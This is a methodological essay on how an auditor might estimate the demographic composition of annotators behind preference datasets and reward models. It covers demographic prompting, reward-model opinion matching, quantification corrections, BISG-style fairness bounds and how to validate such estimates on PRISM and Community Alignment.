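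HUMAINE also has few votes to work with once an auditor divides it by group and by pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a version with about 174,000 votes, narrowed to 15 models so that each group has enough data to connect them. The smallest ethnic group it lists then has 1,392 votes, an average of 13 for each of the 105 pairs of models. A rate based on 13 votes has a margin of error of about 27 points.

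Community Alignment comes closer to what the method needs, because several people judged each of its shared prompts. With five people from each group, the rates for a single prompt would be too imprecise to be much use. Pooled across all 2,582 prompts, a rate such as how often women choose the more formal reply could have a margin of error of about one percentage point. But that rate might not hold for the undocumented dataset, which contains different prompts and replies. The safest course would be to recruit people with known demographics to judge a sample of items from the undocumented dataset.

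Even then, the groups might hardly differ, and if p_A and p_B are equal, no number of judgments will reveal the composition. Zhang and colleagues found that language models tend to give similar answers to the same prompt, which leaves people with different tastes little to disagree about, so they generated more varied replies for Community Alignment. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people picked the better of two actions for each scenario. The rate at which they chose actions expressing a given trait was consistent across all recorded demographic groups.

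The auditor would therefore have to look for items on which groups answer differently. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which trains models to express particular groups' opinions, drops survey questions on which all the groups have the same most common answer. That rule would be too strict for an audit, because two groups can share a most common answer but choose it at very different rates, such as 90% and 60%. Keeping only the items with the biggest gaps is also risky, because in a small sample many of those gaps are partly due to chance. To avoid overstating the gaps, the auditor should select items using one sample of people and measure the rates with another.

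Evidence about how groups rate single responses is easier to find than evidence about how they choose between two. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that Black participants rated responses as 58% more sensitive than White participants did, and that men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did. Such ratings can't substitute for choices, because someone who rates both responses more generously than another person does may still prefer the same one.

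### Guessing each person's group from their answers

With annotator IDs, an auditor could try to classify individuals by their choices before counting them. If two equally large groups choose the warning 54% and 50% of the time, and everyone in a group has the same taste, an auditor with 67 comparisons per person (the median in Community Alignment) could classify about 63% of people correctly. If people instead typically differ from their group's average by ten percentage points, accuracy can't exceed about 58%, however many choices each person makes.

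Answers to direct questions might reveal more than choices do. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, studied people who had rated comments for toxicity and had also answered a survey. It asked, among other things, which sites they used, whether they had seen toxic comments, and whether they thought technology improved people's lives. A model then predicted their demographics from the answers:

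| Trait | Accuracy from survey answers | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63% | 52% |
| Education | 57% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 40% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 31% |
| LGBT status | 38% | 81% |

For race, the model was right 47% of the time, and Jaggi and colleagues give a majority baseline of 9%. That baseline is hard to believe, because the largest group could be that small only if there were at least 12 groups. The model improved modestly on the baseline for the other traits, except LGBT status, where it did far worse.

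The researchers also had a model learn a list of numbers for each annotator to help predict that person's toxicity ratings. The lists didn't form distinct clusters by demographic group. This is weak evidence, because each person had rated only 20 comments and the lists didn't improve the predictions much.

An auditor could instead drop the demographic labels and look for clusters of people with similar tastes. In a small simulation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), a model that allowed for two annotators recovered their different preferences from their mixed comparisons, without IDs. However, the researchers knew there were two annotators and how each made choices. In general, several mixtures can fit the same data. For example, a rate of 51.6% could also come from two equal groups at 53.2% and 50%. *On the identifiability of mixtures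 of ranking models* (2022) notes that for some standard models of choice, including the one behind most reward models, researchers don't fully understand when comparisons determine a unique mixture. Clusters also have no demographic labels, so one might consist of younger people, or of people of all ages who like long answers.

### Simulated group members

Measuring group rates is expensive, so an auditor may be tempted to have a language model answer as a member of each group and use its choices instead. This technique, demographic prompting, adds a description such as "You are a 45-year-old woman" to the instructions.

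Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested it on 23 models with downloadable weights and 43,402 human judgments of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They compared how far each group's average rating differed from everyone's average with how far the models' ratings moved when they played that group. Here are some of the results for models trained to follow instructions, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

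| Judgment | Group | Real difference from the average | Shift when models played the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Offensiveness | White | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Offensiveness | Men | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Politeness | Asian | −2.7 | +2.9 |
| Politeness | White | −0.1 | +5.1 |

The models exaggerated the difference between Black and White annotators and produced a false difference between women and men. Using the false difference in the mixture equation gives absurd estimates. If every annotator were a woman, the real average would be 0.3 points above the overall mean, and the simulated rates would imply that only 16% of the annotators were women. The estimate would rise to 23% women if every annotator were a man.

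The politeness ratings have a different problem. Asian annotators gave lower ratings than White annotators, and the models reproduced a gap of about the right size. But prompting the models to play almost any group raised their politeness ratings, so an auditor who used the simulated rates without correction would calculate that an all-White set of annotators was 236% Asian. Subtracting the shift common to all groups would help in this case, but an auditor without real group data couldn't tell when the remaining gaps were accurate.

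Without a demographic description, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, so leaving it out doesn't make a model neutral. Larger models matched people better overall, but adding a description helped them no more than it helped smaller ones. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested versions of the models without instruction training. Descriptions generally moved these versions' ratings closer to those of the groups named, but playing a Black annotator raised their offensiveness ratings by only 0.5 points, compared with a real difference of 5.2.

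More detailed descriptions don't reliably improve agreement with human annotators. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the available traits on five tasks and five fairly small models. Where descriptions helped, one to three traits usually worked best, and listing all of them made agreement worse. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On toxicity, Mistral 7B's kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.32 when the description gave LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, mentioning race reduced Llama's kappa from 0.35 to 0.25.

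The best combination of traits varied by task and by model. Eight traits give 255 possible combinations, so some of the best performers probably came out on top by chance. An auditor could find the right combination only by checking it against real judgments from the groups in question, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

An easy partial check is to also test descriptions that contain irrelevant details. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared demographic descriptions with "placebo" ones that gave a person's house number, zodiac sign or favourite colour. If a model's choices change as much for a house number as for an age, the auditor shouldn't trust the effect of age. The paper found notable effects of gender, race and age in GPT-4o and Claude, but a model can respond strongly to a description and still misrepresent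 the group.

### Matching a reward model's opinions

If the comparisons are secret but a reward model trained on them is public, an auditor might try to infer who the annotators were from the reward model's opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) developed a way to compare such opinions with those of 60 groups of survey respondents. Each reward model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages that add up to 100%, then compared them with the percentage of each group that gave each answer.

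For answers with a natural order, the measure of similarity is:

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the share of one distribution that has to move to turn it into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Suppose a reward model gives "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" 50%, 30% and 20%, and a group gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. Moving ten percentage points two steps, from "agree" to "disagree", makes the model's distribution match the group's, so W is 0.2 and the alignment is 0.9.

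Elle applied this to seven public reward models. How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on which model it was. In a similar test with PRISM's participants, alignment with the whole sample ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to rank the groups in the same order, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They best matched people from the American South who had less formal education.

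Some of the models' training data came from an AI, so the match doesn't show that such people trained them. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that GPT-4 supplied the preferences for Starling, one of the seven models. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, a dataset created by the developers of UltraRM, another of the seven. At least two of the models therefore learned wholly or partly from judgments with no human annotator behind them, yet they fit the shared pattern. The best-matching group also doesn't resemble the mostly degree-holding annotators in the InstructGPT and HH-RLHF surveys.

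Agreement between models also varied by trait. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.05 for citizenship. It was 0.42 for education and 0.3 for ethnicity, two of the traits an auditor would most want to know.

Part of the pattern could be a side effect of the measure. As Occhipinti and colleagues point out, a spread-out set of predictions tends to match a spread-out set of human answers, even if the predictions reflect nothing about the group. For example, a reward model with no preference among three answers gives each a third. Its alignment is 0.95 with a divided group (40%, 30%, 30%) and 0.70 with a more united one (70%, 20%, 10%). In Elle's results, supporters of "other" parties matched well and groups with more extreme political views matched poorly, which may simply be because people with extreme views agree with one another more.

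Averages over many questions can hide further differences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines 27 reward models, including some newer than Elle's. The leading models preferred sentences that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred sentences that confirmed stereotypes about gender and professions. These opposite tendencies could cancel out and give an overall bias score near zero. An auditor who saw only that score might conclude that the annotators had no leaning either way.

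#### Starling's view of the world

Ryan and colleagues had already shown how misleading such a match can be. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. They compared its average ranking with Gallup polls of Americans on about 20 countries. The correlation was 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 one. Britain, Canada and Japan were near the top of both lists, and North Korea was at the bottom.

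Starling's annotator was GPT-4, but an auditor might reasonably have guessed that the annotators were American. Even if people had done the labelling, the match with American polls wouldn't have been strong evidence, because Ryan and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with polls from other countries. Germans or Australians might rank the same countries similarly.

### Identical data, different values

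A reward model usually starts out as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, and it keeps some of what it learned there. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, by having them score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

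The difference extended beyond two words. Psychologists distinguish words about achieving one's own goals, such as "success" and "skills", from words about relationships, such as "friends" and "family". Llama-based reward models ranked the goal words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the relationship words lower. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same split before any preference training.

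To rule out other explanations, they trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed until about a third of the way through but never closed. An auditor who inferred the annotators' values from these models would have described two different groups, even though both models were trained on the same judgments.

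More data reduced the influence of the starting model. In experiments by Christian and colleagues, about 100,000 comparisons or more were enough to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. But reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, perhaps because their developers used a training method that preserves more of the original model. Christian and colleagues tested only a few starting models and concentrated on two kinds of value, so we don't know how many comparisons would be enough for opinions on, say, immigration.

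This also suggests why Elle's seven models could resemble the same groups without having similar annotators. Their starting models had probably been trained on much of the same internet text.

One way to separate the two influences is to train reward models on the comparisons from several starting points and look for what the data changed in all of them. This requires the comparisons, so an auditor who has only the finished reward model can't do it. An auditor who has the comparisons could count the choices directly and wouldn't need a reward model.

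Inferring who the annotators were is even harder from the finished chatbot alone. Ryan and colleagues compared Starling's reward model with the chatbot it helped train, and found that their rankings of countries had little in common. The chatbot's ranking closely resembled those of other chatbots built on the same model, Mistral 7B. The preference training probably included few questions about the merits of countries, so it left the chatbot's ranking largely unchanged.

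## Turning individual guesses into a share and testing the result

Most classifiers guess about one annotator at a time, whereas an auditor wants to know what share of the annotators belong to each group. Counting the guesses usually gives the wrong share, however large the dataset. Quantification means estimating a class's share of a sample directly, without needing each individual label to be right. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, trace the name to a 2005 paper by Forman and list uses in market research, ecology and epidemiology.

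### Why counting labels gives the wrong share

Suppose 400 of 1,000 annotators are women. A classifier recognises half of them (a recall of 0.50, which Llama achieved with complete ChatGPT histories) and mislabels an assumed 5% of the men as women. It labels 200 women and 30 men as women, so counting its labels gives a share of 23% instead of the true 40%.

If p is the true share of women, the share whom the classifier labels as women is:

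flagged share = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

With these error rates, the missed women and the mislabelled men cancel out only if about 9% of the annotators are women. Even if every annotator were a woman, the estimated share of women would be 50%.

### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for p:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

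In the example, (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.40, which is correct. This is the mixture equation from the previous section, with the classifier's labels in place of the annotators' choices. It has the same weakness, because it divides by a difference that may be small.

Here the difference is 0.45, so the correction multiplies any chance error in the flagged share by about 2.2. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 2.6 points for the 23% and about 6 points for the corrected 40%. With 115 people, the number who produced HH-RLHF, the margin for the corrected share would be about 17 points.

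These margins are correct only if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. In practice, the auditor has to measure them on people whose gender is on record. With a reference sample of 100 women and 100 men, the margin for 1,000 annotators would grow from about 6 points to 12.

The false-positive rate matters as much as recall. It was 8% on the ChatGPT histories, not 5%. If it were also 8% in the example, the classifier would flag 24.8% of the annotators, and an auditor who assumed 5% would estimate that 44% were women.

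#### When recall changes

A classifier's recall depends on what people write. If the annotators discussed their own lives more than the people in the reference sample did, the classifier might recognise 70% of the women instead of 50%. It would then flag 31% of the annotators as women, and the same correction would return 58%, although the true share is still 40%.

| True share of women | Flagged if recall is 0.50 | Corrected estimate | Flagged if recall is 0.70 | Estimate if the auditor still assumes 0.50 |
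|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 20% | 18% | 29% |
| 40% | 23% | 40% | 31% | 58% |
| 60% | 32% | 60% | 44% | 87% |
| 80% | 41% | 80% | 57% | 116% |

An auditor would notice that an estimate of 116% is wrong, but 58% looks plausible, even though the uncorrected count of 31% would have been closer to the truth. More data would narrow the margin of error around 58% without correcting the estimate.

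An auditor who is unsure of the classifier's recall can report a range instead of a single estimate. If the classifier flags 23% of the annotators as women and its recall is between 0.40 and 0.70, women's share could be anywhere from 28% to 51%, before allowing for random error.

#### More than two groups

With several groups, the auditor needs a table of how often the classifier assigns members of each group to every other group. Each guessed share is a weighted sum of the true shares, so the auditor solves the equations together for the true shares.

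This correction fails if the classifier never uses one of the labels. On PRISM, Kimi never guessed that anybody was 55 or older, so its guesses fell into only two age groups, too few to work out the shares of three. For the oldest group alone, recall and the false-positive rate are both zero, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

### Averaging probabilities

Many classifiers can give a probability instead of a label. An auditor can estimate the share of women by averaging the annotators' probabilities of being women. Someone with a 70% chance of being a woman then counts as 0.7 instead of 1, so the estimate keeps the classifier's uncertainty.

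The average is right if the probabilities are calibrated for the audited dataset, meaning, for example, that 30% of the people given a 30% probability of being a woman are women. But calibration depends on how common women are in the dataset. Suppose the classifier learned from equal numbers of women and men and uses a single clue, which 50% of women and 5% of men show. In the training data, 10 of every 11 people who show the clue are women, so the classifier gives anyone who shows it a 91% probability of being a woman and everyone else 34%.

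In a dataset with 40% women, 23% of people show the clue, so the average probability of being a woman is 0.23 × 91% + 0.77 × 34%, or about 47%. With 20% women, the average is 42%. Both estimates are too close to the 50% share of women in the training data because the clue is weak and the classifier relies heavily on that share.

### Adjusting for a changed base rate

Expectation-maximisation, which Saerens and colleagues applied to this problem in 2002, repeatedly replaces that starting share with a better one. It works on odds, the probability that someone is a woman divided by the probability that the person is a man:

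1. Start with the share of women in the training data and average the classifier's probabilities to get a new share.
2. Multiply each person's original odds by (odds implied by the new share) / (odds implied by the training share).
3. Convert the odds back into probabilities and average them again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the share stops changing.

In the example with 40% women, the successive averages are 47.5%, 45.5%, 44.1% and 43.0%, and they converge to 40%. With a single yes-or-no clue, the correction gives the same answer. With richer text, expectation-maximisation can do better because it distinguishes strong evidence from weak, but it needs probabilities that were well calibrated on the training data. A language model's stated confidence, such as "90% confident", may not be calibrated in this way.

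Another method, HDy, compares whole distributions of scores. It mixes the scores of known women and known men in different proportions to find the mixture that most closely matches the scores in the audited dataset.

### What has to stay the same

All these methods apply something learned from people whose group is known to people whose group isn't, and they differ in what must be the same for both sets of people.

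The correction, expectation-maximisation and HDy all assume prior probability shift, which means that the groups' shares may differ between the two datasets, but women in one must write like women in the other, and likewise for men. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) studies estimation under this assumption. González and colleagues note that the correction's error tends to zero as the sample grows if the assumption holds, but that the assumption is hard to verify in practice.

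Averaging probabilities instead assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of texts may change but the people who write a given kind of text are as likely to be women as before.

To see why the distinction matters, suppose an undocumented dataset contains more programming prompts than the auditor's reference sample. This could have happened in several ways:

- The developer hired more men, and men in both datasets write about programming more often than women. The correction would work, but averaging would underestimate the change.
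- The developer recruited on programming forums, where the share of women is the same as among the programmers in the reference sample. Averaging would work. The correction could fail, because the women in the new dataset write about programming more than the women in the reference sample did.
- The developer told everyone to write about programming. Neither method would work, because the topic no longer says anything about who wrote the prompt.

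The auditor would see the same increase in programming prompts each time, so the text alone may not reveal which method to use.

Simplifying the classifier can also make the averaged estimate wrong, according to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022). Suppose women are 40% of the students and 10% of the professionals who write about programming, and the reference sample contains equal numbers of each. A classifier that ignores whether someone is a student or a professional gives everyone a 25% probability of being a woman. If the audited annotators are all students, the estimate will be 25% instead of 40%.

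González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and found no method that worked well under all of them. Many methods that did well when only the groups' shares changed were not robust to other changes. One of their examples is a system that tracks opinions of a politician on Twitter. In 2017, Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet to 280 characters, so both positive and negative tweets could look different from those the system was trained on. Moving from social media to chatbot prompts changes the text's length, purpose and audience.

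### Tests of quantification on demographic groups

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) compares these methods in more than 700,000 estimates. Its aim is to find out, without records of applicants' groups, whether a model that makes decisions, for example about loans, approves one group more often than another.

They estimate each group's share separately among approved and rejected applicants, then convert the shares into approval rates. For example, suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and women are 30% of the approved and 50% of the rejected. Out of 100 applicants, 15 women were approved and 25 were rejected, so the approval rate for women is 37.5%. The rate for men is 35 out of 60, or 58%, so the gap is 21 points.

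They used three datasets: 45,222 people from a 1994 American survey, 5,278 defendants in Florida, and 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank. They divided each into a part for training the decision model, a reference sample with known groups, and a test set. Then they changed one thing at a time. Here are the average errors on the American survey, where the groups were women and men:

| What changed | Counting labels | Averaging probabilities | Correcting the count | Expectation-maximisation | Reusing the reference sample's shares |
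|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares in the test set | 38.2 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 39.7 |
| Group shares in the reference sample | 23.0 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 29.5 |
| Size of the reference sample | 12.0 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Who was in the decision model's training data | 11.2 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Outcomes in the decision model's training data | 15.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The errors are in the estimated gap between approval rates, measured in percentage points. The gap can range from −100 to 100 points, and it varied from about −70 to 90 when the researchers changed the groups' shares in the test set. An error of 5.5 points therefore doesn't mean that the method would estimate the share of women to within 5.5 points.

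Expectation-maximisation did best when the groups' shares changed. When they didn't, simply assuming that the test set had the same composition as the reference sample gave an error of about one point. The correction did worse because it added noise when there was no change to correct.

The other two datasets were harder. When the shares in the test set changed, expectation-maximisation had an average error of 17 points for the defendants and 19 for the bank customers. For the defendants, the correction had an error of 50 points, while reusing the reference sample's shares had an error of 35.

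The results also depended on the classifier. The figures above come from logistic regression, which produces probabilities directly. The researchers also tried support vector machines, whose scores have to be converted into probabilities. With support vector machines, expectation-maximisation's error for the bank customers rose from 17 to 45 points when the reference sample's shares changed. Reusing the shares gave an error of 21 points.

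Fabris and colleagues also found that a method could estimate a group's share well without classifying individuals well. Applying the correction to probabilities greatly improved the estimated shares but didn't change the classifier's accuracy for individuals, which in some tests was worse than random. An auditor therefore doesn't necessarily need a better classifier to get a better estimate of composition.

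#### Which tests resemble an audit of preference data

The two experiments that changed the groups' shares are relevant to an auditor whose training data come from social media, because the share of women in those data may differ from the share among the annotators. The experiment with smaller reference samples resembles an audit in which only a few annotators' demographics are available, but even its smallest sample had 1,000 people, more than most annotation teams have in total. The experiments that changed the decision model's training data do not apply when an auditor only wants to estimate composition.

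Members of a group may look different in preference data than they do on Reddit or X. This is probably the biggest problem in moving between them, and none of the five experiments deliberately tested it. The closest was an extra experiment that calibrated one estimator on the whole reference sample instead of separate ones on approved and rejected applicants. Approved women aren't typical of all women, so the error rates no longer matched. Expectation-maximisation and the correction applied to probabilities then performed much worse, and could estimate the shares less accurately than a plain count. Averaging probabilities was barely affected.

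The researchers also worked with facts such as occupation, education and payment history, so they didn't have to guess from text. Their results show that quantification can work despite large changes in composition, but not how accurate it would be on chatbot prompts.

### Using guesses to compare groups' choices

An auditor who has guessed everyone's group may also want to know whether the groups chose differently. Lenders and regulators have long faced this problem, because American law generally prevents lenders from asking applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, but regulators still have to check for discrimination.

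#### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname with figures on where members of each group live:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The symbol ∝ means that the auditor calculates the right-hand side for every group and scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are White and half are Black, and that one in 10,000 White Americans and four in 10,000 Black Americans live in a certain neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there has an 80% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

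The American consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally, which settled for $98 million. Critics pointed to studies in which the method exaggerated racial disparities. Auditors of preference data will rarely have names and addresses, but they face the same problem when they guess from text.

#### Thresholds and weights

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains the source of the exaggeration. Analysts often assign people to a group when their estimated probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and leave out anyone who doesn't reach the threshold for any group. This works badly if the clue used to infer people's group is also related to the outcome.

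In one of their examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. But a 50% threshold assigns the whole rich neighbourhood to group A and the whole poor one to group B, so the estimated gap is 100 points.

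Their alternative is to weight each person by the probability that they belong to each group. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. In this example, that gives the correct gap of 40 points.

The weighted estimate is correct here because neighbours had the same chance of approval whatever their group. In a second example, the bank favours group B within each neighbourhood:

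| Neighbourhood | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 70 people, 70% approved | 30 people, 80% approved |
| Poor | 30 people, 20% approved | 70 people, 30% approved |

The true gap is 10 points in group A's favour, while the threshold method gives 46. Weighting gives 18, which is closer but still wrong because it assigns neighbours from both groups the same approval rate.

Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications, for which lenders do record race, using only location to guess it. The threshold method overestimated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and a higher threshold made this worse. It also left 6.5% of applicants unclassified at a threshold of 50%, and 63% at 90%. Weighting underestimated the gaps, because White applicants usually had higher approval rates than their Black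 and Hispanic neighbours.

In preference data, topic could have the same role as neighbourhood. Suppose a classifier labels people who ask about programming as men and people who ask about relationships as women, and everyone prefers shorter answers to programming questions. The auditor would conclude that men prefer shorter answers, even if women and men who asked the same question made the same choices. Keeping only the annotators the classifier is most confident about could make this error worse.

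#### What the data can't settle

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the problem usually has no unique answer. They consider an analyst with one dataset that links the clues to outcomes and another that links the clues to groups. Unless the clues perfectly predict either the group or the outcome, many different gaps in outcomes between groups fit both datasets equally well, even with unlimited data. The analyst can get a single answer by adding an assumption, such as that people with the same clues get the same outcomes whatever their group, but can't confirm that assumption from the two datasets.

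The analyst can still calculate the range of possible gaps. With two groups, the analyst applies the Duncan–Davis bounds to each set of people who share a clue, then adds up the results. In the second lending example, the rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 73 approvals, so between 43 and 70 of those approvals went to group A. The poor neighbourhood has 30 people from group A and 27 approvals, so between 0 and 27 went to group A. Group A's approval rate is therefore between 43% and 97%. Since the two groups are equally large and the bank approved 100 people, the gap could range from 14 points in group B's favour to 94 points in group A's.

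Real mortgage data gave similarly discouraging results. With location and income as clues, the ranges were wide and included both the true gaps and zero. Better clues helped in a study of how well an algorithm chose doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,891 patients. Using genetic variants related to both race and the right dose, Kallus and colleagues could establish that the algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose. A chatbot prompt is usually much weaker evidence of its author's gender than those variants are of race.

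Knowing the true group of only some people can narrow the range of possible values for a gap between groups. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, used a small subset with recorded demographics to check how guesses, true groups and outcomes were related. When these relationships ran in the required directions, two simple estimates bounded the true gap from above and below. On American voter data, these ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

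### A validation procedure

An auditor can test a method by hiding the demographics in PRISM or Community Alignment and trying to recover them. The auditor first has to decide whether to estimate each group's share of annotators or its share of judgments. In Community Alignment, these shares could differ considerably, because the busiest annotator held 249 conversations, nearly ten times the median.

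The auditor then divides the people at random into a calibration half and a test half, keeping each person's conversations in the same half. The auditor uses the calibration half to estimate the classifier's recall and false-positive rate. If the real audit would use a classifier trained on Reddit, the test should use that classifier, not a better one trained on PRISM.

The auditor draws many samples from the test half, in which women make up 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the people. González and colleagues call this the artificial prevalence protocol, and note that some researchers criticise it for including unrealistic compositions. The samples should be as large as the undocumented dataset's workforce, since a method that works for 1,000 people may be useless for 115. Small groups limit the shares the auditor can test. If the test half contains only 40 people aged 55 or over, they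 can't make up more than 35% of a sample of 115 unless some appear twice.

Natural differences within a dataset provide a more realistic test. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment in two waves, April–May and September–October 2025. If the records show who took part in each wave, an auditor could calibrate on the spring annotators and estimate the composition of the autumn ones. Calibrating on one country and testing on another would be harder, and closer to what happens when a vendor changes its workforce.

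#### Reading the results

A graph with the true share on the horizontal axis and the estimate on the vertical axis makes errors easy to see, because perfect estimates lie on the diagonal. With a recall of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a plain count rises from 5% to only 50% as the true share goes from 0% to 100%. A successful correction moves these estimates onto the diagonal.

The shape of any remaining error suggests its cause. If recall is 0.70 but the auditor assumed 0.50, the line starts at zero and rises 1.44 points for every point of true share. If the false-positive rate is 8% but the auditor assumed 5%, the line starts at about 7% and meets the diagonal at 100%.

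The auditor should make a separate graph for each demographic group, and for women in different countries or age groups if there are enough of them. A method could be right on average because it overestimates the share of women among Americans and underestimates it among Indians. The auditor should also count how often the reported margins contain the true share. A 95% margin that contains it only 60% of the time is misleading even if the average error is small.

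#### Moving between datasets

Success within one dataset is weak evidence that the method will work on an undocumented one, so the next step is to calibrate it on PRISM and test it on Community Alignment, then do the reverse. The auditor would have to restrict the comparison to English text that people wrote themselves and to demographic categories that both datasets record. Otherwise, the test would partly measure how well the method handles other languages or ready-made prompts.

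If the error grows from 3 points within each dataset to 15 between them, the larger figure is the better guide to the error in a real audit. Even that may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinions and not to consider what the company or other people might value. Annotators who have to follow detailed rules may write and choose less like other members of their groups, which would increase the error most for methods that rely on choices or written explanations.

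#### Comparing with a constant guess

Any method should beat giving the same answer every time, such as 50% women or the share in the calibration data. The range of compositions in the test affects how hard that is. If the true shares run from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, always guessing 50% gives an average error of 26 points. If they run only from 40% to 60%, the average error is 6 points. A method with an average error of 8 points would be much better than always guessing 50% in the first test but worse in the second. The auditor should report results for the compositions that are plausible for the undocumented dataset as well as for the whole range.

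The auditor should also decide before the test how large an error would make the method useless, because almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards. The limit depends on the question. Estimates must be within about 8 percentage points of the truth to distinguish a dataset that is one-third women from one that is half women. For that question, an auditor might commit to abandoning the method if more than 5% of estimates miss by more than 8 points when the method is moved from one dataset to another, or if it fails to beat the constant guess. The auditor would need a stricter limit to detect whether a group with a 5% share is missing altogether.

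No published study seems to have done this kind of validation on preference data, though one may exist. The closest is Neplenbroek and colleagues' test of Kimi on PRISM, which scored guesses about individual conversations but didn't estimate the composition of samples with varying shares of each group. Gender and English proficiency would be sensible traits to start with, since they were the only ones on which Kimi beat the majority baseline.

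## What a demographic estimate says about representativeness

A dataset's annotators can match the target population on age, gender and country without sharing its views. Even if an auditor knows the dataset's exact composition, such a match does not imply that a model trained on the annotators' choices will serve the population well.

Take a bank that wants a chatbot for its customers, half of whom are 55 or older. It recruits annotators online and makes sure that half of them are 55 or older too. In one comparison, the first reply tells the customer to phone the bank and the second explains how to use the app:

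| Age | Customers who prefer the phone reply | Annotators who prefer the phone reply |
|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 30% | 30% |
| 55 or older | 80% | 40% |
| Everyone | 55% | 35% |

The older annotators are unusual for their age, because people who look for work online tend to be comfortable with apps. Most customers prefer the phone reply, but a reward model trained on these annotators will score the app reply higher. Weighting the data by age wouldn't help, because the age groups already have the right shares. *Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar warning about its own survey, that crowdworkers' opinions may not represent those of the wider population.

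This couldn't happen if everyone in an age group agreed, because any of its members would then represent the group's views. The value of a demographic match therefore depends on how well people's demographics predict their judgments.

### How well demographics predict judgments

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) studied 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans about whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's judgments. They then added a layer for each demographic group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they also assigned people to groups at random.

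Using the real groups didn't significantly improve predictions for any gender, age, education or sexual-orientation group. For women, the macro F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

This was a demanding test because the basic model already used each annotator's judgments of other comments. An annotator's age may add nothing to predictions when those judgments are available, yet still help when they are not, as for an auditor who has only a demographic estimate.

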